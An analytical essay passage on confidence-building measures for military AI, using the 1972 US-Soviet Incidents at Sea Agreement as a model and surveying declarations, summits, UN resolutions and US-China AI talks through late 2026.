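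Undisputed terms may cause more accidents than disputed ones. Diplomats know that "control" is contested and will ask what it means, but few would think to ask about "confirmed" or "reliable". Officials could find such terms with little effort by giving officers from two navies the same 20 short incident descriptions and asking which involve an unauthorized action, a failure or a loss of control. If the officers classified 18 the same way, the terms would be good enough to use in messages between the navies, but if they agreed on only 11, the navies would know which terms to leave out.

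Separate definitions also work better than consensus for contested terms. The P5 could agree on 227 terms partly because they left out deterrence. Brookings and Tsinghua could include human control because neither team needed the other's approval. Governments that have signed a vague phrase could likewise each publish what they take it to mean. They would keep the agreement, and both sides could read where they disagree. Jiang, the Fudan scholar, writes that defining "meaningful human control" in practice needs more research into how armed forces use AI, so officials would have to supply much of the detail themselves.

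## Confidence-building measures the shared terms could support

Confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines and codes of conduct, lower the risk of war by misunderstanding without limiting arsenals. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, puts the AI arrangements that the United States and China made in September 2026 in this category. She does not count them as arms control because they restrict neither country's technology and include no way to verify or enforce anything.

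Confidence-building measures took hold after the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both superpowers. In June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders to reduce the risk of accidental war. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, uses the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which dealt with dangerous maneuvers by warships, as a model for AI.

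### What the two navies agreed in 1972

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews shadowed one another at close range, aimed guns at each other's ships and steered across each other's bows. The destroyer USS Walker collided with two Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed in the Norwegian Sea just after flying low past the carrier USS Essex, and the Soviet navy could easily have concluded that the Americans had shot it down.

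The two governments signed an agreement on 25 May 1972, and it took effect that day, according to the catalogue entry for the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972). It contained a handful of rules for captains and pilots:

- Ships keep well clear of one another, and a ship watching a rival formation does not get in its way.
- Crews do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights on their bridges.
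- Pilots do not simulate attacks on ships, perform aerobatics over them or drop objects near them.
- Captains use agreed signals to show what they are about to do.
- Each government gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of exercises that could endanger ships or aircraft.

In May 1973, the governments added a protocol that protected merchant ships and other non-military vessels from simulated attacks. The agreement did not specify a distance for "well clear". Soviet negotiators had wanted fixed distances, but the US Navy preferred to leave the matter to captains.

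American and Soviet naval officers met once a year, alternately in Washington and Moscow, to review the past year's incidents with charts, photographs and film. Between meetings, they sent complaints through naval attachés at the embassies. Most of the delegates had experience with ships, and they kept their disagreements out of the newspapers. They kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when Washington cut most other military contacts. The two sides postponed the 1985 meeting after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany, but held it later.

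Lynn-Jones (1985), in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, put serious incidents at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year in the early 1980s. Some of the fall may have come from the US fleet shrinking from over 900 ships to about 550 in those years, although Soviet ships were spending more time at sea. The attendance record is better evidence, since two hostile navies are unlikely to have kept meeting for nearly two decades about rules that neither found useful. Britain signed a similar agreement with Moscow in 1986, and France did in 1989.

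Both sides could see whether a captain was obeying the agreement, because a photograph shows where a gun is pointing regardless of either side's views on deterrence. The two navies disagreed about almost every purpose of a fleet, but the agreement did not require them to settle those disagreements.

The 1972 rules did not help when a dispute turned on a legal concept. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships, the Yorktown and the Caron, in waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The Americans said they were exercising the right of innocent passage, which the Soviet government interpreted more narrowly. The 1972 rules covered only the high seas. The two governments ended the dispute 19 months later by signing a joint interpretation of the law. They needed shared definitions to settle that dispute, but their navies had agreed to stop aiming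 guns at each other without waiting for them.

### Six proposals for military AI

CNAS lists more than a dozen possible measures. UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, has worked on the same subject since 2022. In a 2023 report, its researcher Ioana Puscas separated dangers within the technology, such as brittle or hacked systems, from dangers to international security, namely miscalculation, escalation and proliferation. The distinction is useful because a measure that reduces one danger may do nothing about another. For example, better tests would make a recognition system less brittle but would not help a frigate's captain understand why a boat has fired near his ship.

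The table compares the six proposals that come up most often, using rival navies as the example.

| Measure | Words both sides must share | Do they share them? | What a rival could check | What each side reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance rules for uncrewed craft | "Uncrewed" and a number | Yes | Nearly everything, by radar and camera | The point at which its craft turn away |
| Markings | "Autonomous", if the mark shows autonomy | No | The mark, but not its truth | Possibly that a craft has lost its radio link |
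| Notice of tests | "Test" | Only for live events | Whether the event matched the notice | Dates, places and types of craft |
| Incident hotline | "Incident" | Only if they define it by visible events | The event, but not its cause | That a system failed |
| Exchange of test standards | "Reliable", "failure" | No | The published method, but not its use | Engineering knowledge |
| Code of conduct | "Responsibility", "control", "judgment" | Only "responsibility" | Very little | Very little |

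Of these measures, distance rules most resemble the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. CNAS proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement" and notes that a rival can observe what an uncrewed boat does but cannot read its code. A rule might bar uncrewed craft from coming within two nautical miles of another navy's crewed ship. It should cover both radio-controlled boats and boats that steer themselves, because they look the same from a distance. The two sides would then not have to argue over which boats are autonomous.

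The size of the zone needs some thought. At 40 knots, a boat crosses two nautical miles in three minutes, which is enough time for a captain to sound an alarm but not to reach anyone ashore. Ten miles would give 15 minutes, but a wider zone is easier to abuse. A navy could drive a rival's drones out of a strait by sailing frigates through it, and it would soon learn where the drones turn round.

Fixed areas are harder to agree on. CNAS suggests keeping autonomous systems out of places such as demilitarised zones or the airspace near civilian flight paths, but notes that governments would fear weakening their territorial claims by staying out of disputed waters. A zone that moves with a ship avoids some of that difficulty because it isn't tied to a particular place.

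A boat could be marked as autonomous with a light or a radio signal, much as fighter pilots already tip a wing to show a rival the missiles underneath. But the marking would be misleading, since the governments define "autonomous" differently. Hardly any craft would carry it under China's 2018 definition, while a great many would under NATO's. A navy might also put it on every boat to make rivals keep their distance, and nobody could prove from outside that it was false. CNAS warns that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be as dangerous as no signal, or more so.

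A mark showing that a boat has no crew would be easy to check. A mark showing that nobody can currently recall the boat would be far more useful to a nervous captain, but it would also reveal to an enemy that its jamming was working. Navies might accept the second mark in peacetime but would certainly switch it off in a war.

Notice of tests has good precedents. In 1988 Washington and Moscow agreed to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead, China and Russia signed a launch agreement in 2009, and Beijing warned several governments before it fired a missile into the Pacific in September 2024. A launch is visible, but most AI tests happen on a computer indoors, so notice could cover only live events, such as a swarm firing at targets in international waters. Navies already warn sailors about firing exercises, so they would only need to add that the weapons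 will fire without a person approving each shot, and rivals would probably send a ship to watch.

An incident hotline needs a threshold for what counts as an incident. Suppose a navy has 100 uncrewed boats at sea and each oversteps one of its programmed limits about once in 100 days. If every lapse counts, the rival gets about one message a day and its duty officers stop reading them. If only shots and approaches within 500 metres of a foreign ship count, there may be one message a month. A threshold based on visible events would also avoid the difference between *shikong* and "loss of control", since the sender would report what happened and could leave the cause for later. That would make it easier to call, because few admirals want to admit a software fault to a rival within minutes.

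CNAS adds that private military channels reduce the pressure to look strong in public, but that such talks are hardest when trust is low and the need is greatest. It also describes how leaders who agree to a ceasefire may be unable to recall boats that have no radio link, so fighting could continue after both sides have ordered it to stop. A hotline message saying how many boats were still out, and when they would run out of fuel, might preserve the ceasefire.

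Exchanging test standards is risky because, if the exchange works, it may give the rival better weapons. An American admiral would want a Chinese recognition system to make fewer mistakes in peacetime, when it might mistake his ships for a threat, but in a war he would prefer it to make more. The two sides also use the word "reliable" differently. An American report that a system is reliable refers to stated conditions, while the Tsinghua experts use the word more broadly. The two sides could exchange procedures and hold back results, much as the US military urges others to conduct legal reviews of new weapons without publishing its own. Cooperation on civilian safety research might be an easier place to start, and CNAS compares it to the joint American and Soviet space mission of 1975.

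Of these measures, a code of conduct needs the most shared terms and is the hardest to verify. CNAS fears that arguments over details could prevent agreement or lead governments to write rival codes, as happened with cyberspace, where the lack of agreed definitions held back confidence-building measures. A code could still help officials who want more testing, because they can quote it to their superiors. An article in Lawfare also argues that governments can lie more easily when there are no agreed rules that others can use to name and shame them.

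### Declarations, summits and votes

Governments have mostly tried codes of conduct, the least demanding measure in the table. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised text that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain and France but not China. Endorsing states say they will conduct legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train personnel to resist automation bias, test systems throughout their life cycles and keep the ability to disengage or deactivate them.

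Most of this resembles the Pentagon's own principles and Directive 3000.09, so Washington could easily promise it. The resemblance also gave Beijing a reason to stay away, since signing a rival's rules can look like accepting its authority to write them. The declaration is not binding, and its main practical value was a plan for the endorsing states to meet and compare how they carry it out, which they first did in Maryland in March 2024. Most of these states are friends of the United States, so the meetings could spread good habits among allies but could not prevent a Chinese frigate from misinterpreting an American boat's actions.

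The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, invited a wider group of participants. The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in February 2023 with South Korea as co-host, and about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action that contained no specific duties. In Seoul in September 2024, about 60 governments endorsed a longer Blueprint for Action, but China sent a delegation and declined to sign. China may have refused because the blueprint included the sentence about human control over "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, which goes further than anything China has accepted, though Chinese officials did not give a detailed reason.

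In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final text. Britain and France signed, but the United States and China did not. The texts had become more specific from one summit to the next, which probably reduced the number of signatures. But the American withdrawal also followed a change of administration, and came less than a month after the country's January 2026 AI strategy, which emphasized speed.

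The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in general on 24 December 2024, with only Russia and North Korea voting against. It asked governments for their views on military AI outside the subject of lethal autonomous weapons, which has its own talks in Geneva. Russia objected that a new forum would split the discussion. The Secretary-General published the replies in 2025. Only a minority of UN members replied, far fewer than had voted for the resolution. Many of those that replied supported sharing national practice, and some proposed confidence-building measures. Governments could use the replies themselves as an easy confidence-building measure, because they are official answers to the same question and anyone can compare them. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, which the United States opposed and which provided for informal exchanges among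 governments in Geneva in 2026.

| Text | Date | Governments in favour | Refused or opposed, among the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 | None |
| Political Declaration | November 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | China |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 | China |
| First General Assembly resolution | December 2024 | 159 | None |
| Second General Assembly resolution | December 2025 | 167 | United States |
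| Summit text, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 | United States, China |

Britain is now trying another forum, the G20. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these is specifically military, and defence ministries would resist independent checks most. Disclosure of incidents has better prospects, because the United States and China have already accepted a version of it. One advantage of the G20 over the REAIM summits is that the United States, China, Russia and India are all members. But it works by consensus and deals mainly with economics, so a vague text is the most likely result.

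### Washington and Beijing since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before President Biden left office, although the two leaders reached their understanding on nuclear decisions that November.

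The subject came up again during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese spokesperson said afterwards that the leaders had agreed on government talks, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Researchers at Fudan University noted that diplomats and science officials had shaped the first round, whereas trade negotiators were now mainly coordinating the AI agenda. Trade teams meet often, which keeps the channel open, but the researchers expected the talks to lean towards export controls and model governance, which have little to do with boats.

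In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York, where the Americans proposed a channel for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. When Xi visited the White House later that month, he and Trump agreed to set up the channel and to hold a dialogue by November. Lonergan reports that the White House described a channel for "SI incidents", meaning super intelligence, while the Chinese readout used the term AI and said it "must be kept under human control". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua was still writing "AI" two months later.

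The difference may be only stylistic, because Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general. But a duty officer who takes the term literally might report a runaway chatbot and not an incident involving a patrol boat with simple recognition software. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent wanted prompt warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to share testing methods. The dialogue would then include two of the six measures, though they would cover advanced models and not weapons specifically.

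In separate talks, the Chinese and U.S. militaries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) reports that their working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation. In mid-November the Russian magazine Profile, citing the *South China Morning Post*, wrote that disagreement within the Trump administration was slowing the memorandum and that negotiators hoped to finish before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Bessent did not mention a signature in his account of that meeting.

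A mistaken shot from a drone boat could therefore be covered by neither track. Trade officials run the talks that produced the AI channel, and the memorandum that would suit the navies may still be unsigned. The simplest remedy would be to add uncrewed craft to the military memorandum and define an incident by what happened, without using the word "AI".

The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced a larger result the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first promise would rule out a ship's gun that fires by itself, while the second would allow the gun, the drone boat and a campaign in which software picked every target after a president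 had ordered the war.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi spoke about AI in general and said the two countries should ensure it always remains under human control. If the leaders did agree on a rule for military operations, its wording matters a great deal, and Bessent's television interview is a poor source for it. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could publish a sentence that both governments sign.

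Since May, China and the United States have also both said they want a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase that could add to the confusion. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares their accounts and finds that Washington used the phrase to frame a package of deals, while Beijing presented it as a doctrine for the whole relationship. Arms control specialists still use "strategic stability" in the narrower nuclear sense. An AI measure "in support of strategic stability" could now mean one that guards against surprise attack or one that helps trade.

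### Who loses by being open

Chinese officials have long objected that transparency favours the stronger side, because showing its missiles may help a country with many to deter rivals but reveals the weakness of a country with few. This is a serious argument about warheads, and it partly explains why the State Council Information Office prefers openness about intentions to openness about numbers. It also fits what Chinese engineers write in military journals, where most think the United States is ahead in AI.

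The objection is much weaker against rules for visible conduct. If a Chinese boat keeps two miles from an American frigate, the frigate's crew learns only what it could already see on radar. The objection is strongest against markings and notices of tests, because an observer who collected them for a year could work out how many autonomous craft a navy has and where it keeps them. Exchanging test methods might favour the side that is behind, which would have more to learn. The Chinese fear of exposure and the American fear of improving a rival's weapons therefore apply to different measures, and negotiators could choose ones that trouble neither government much.

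American doubts are about whether China keeps its word. The two governments signed a maritime consultation agreement in 1998 and rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014, but CNAS notes that incidents continued. Chinese officers did not attend a scheduled maritime safety meeting in December 2020. China suspended several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and in February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart about a Chinese balloon. In October 2023, the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade.

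Beijing, however, objects to American surveillance flights near its coast and suspects that rules for safe encounters mainly make those flights safer. This was less of a problem for the 1972 agreement, because the American and Soviet fleets both sailed far from home and each wanted room to watch the other.

Some evidence points the other way. Risky intercepts fell after Xi and Biden met in November 2023 and restored military contacts, so Chinese pilots evidently can follow safety rules when their leaders want them to. India and China's confidence-building agreements did not prevent deadly fighting on their border in 2020, but soldiers on both sides mostly refrained from using firearms, and CNAS thinks this probably reduced deaths. In 2020 PLA Senior Colonel Zhou Bo also publicly recommended confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement.

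Cheating would also do the United States little harm under most of these measures. If Beijing doesn't answer a hotline, Washington is no worse off than before. The danger arises when someone relies on a false signal, as when a captain holds fire because a light indicates that a boat is under a person's control. A rule about distance is therefore safer than a rule about markings, because a captain can see when a boat has come too close. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials consider talks useful even with an untrustworthy partner, because Washington learns something about China's progress and weaknesses.

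Chinese officials could raise the same doubts about Washington. The United States wrote the Political Declaration in 2023 and endorsed the Seoul blueprint in 2024, then voted against the Assembly's resolution in 2025 and refused to sign in A Coruña. A measure that depends on one president's signature may end when that president leaves office. The 1972 naval agreement outlasted five American presidents and the Soviet Union, whose side Russia took over. The annual meeting of naval officers probably contributed a lot to the agreement's survival, because after a few years people in both navies had careers, habits and friendships that depended on keeping it going.
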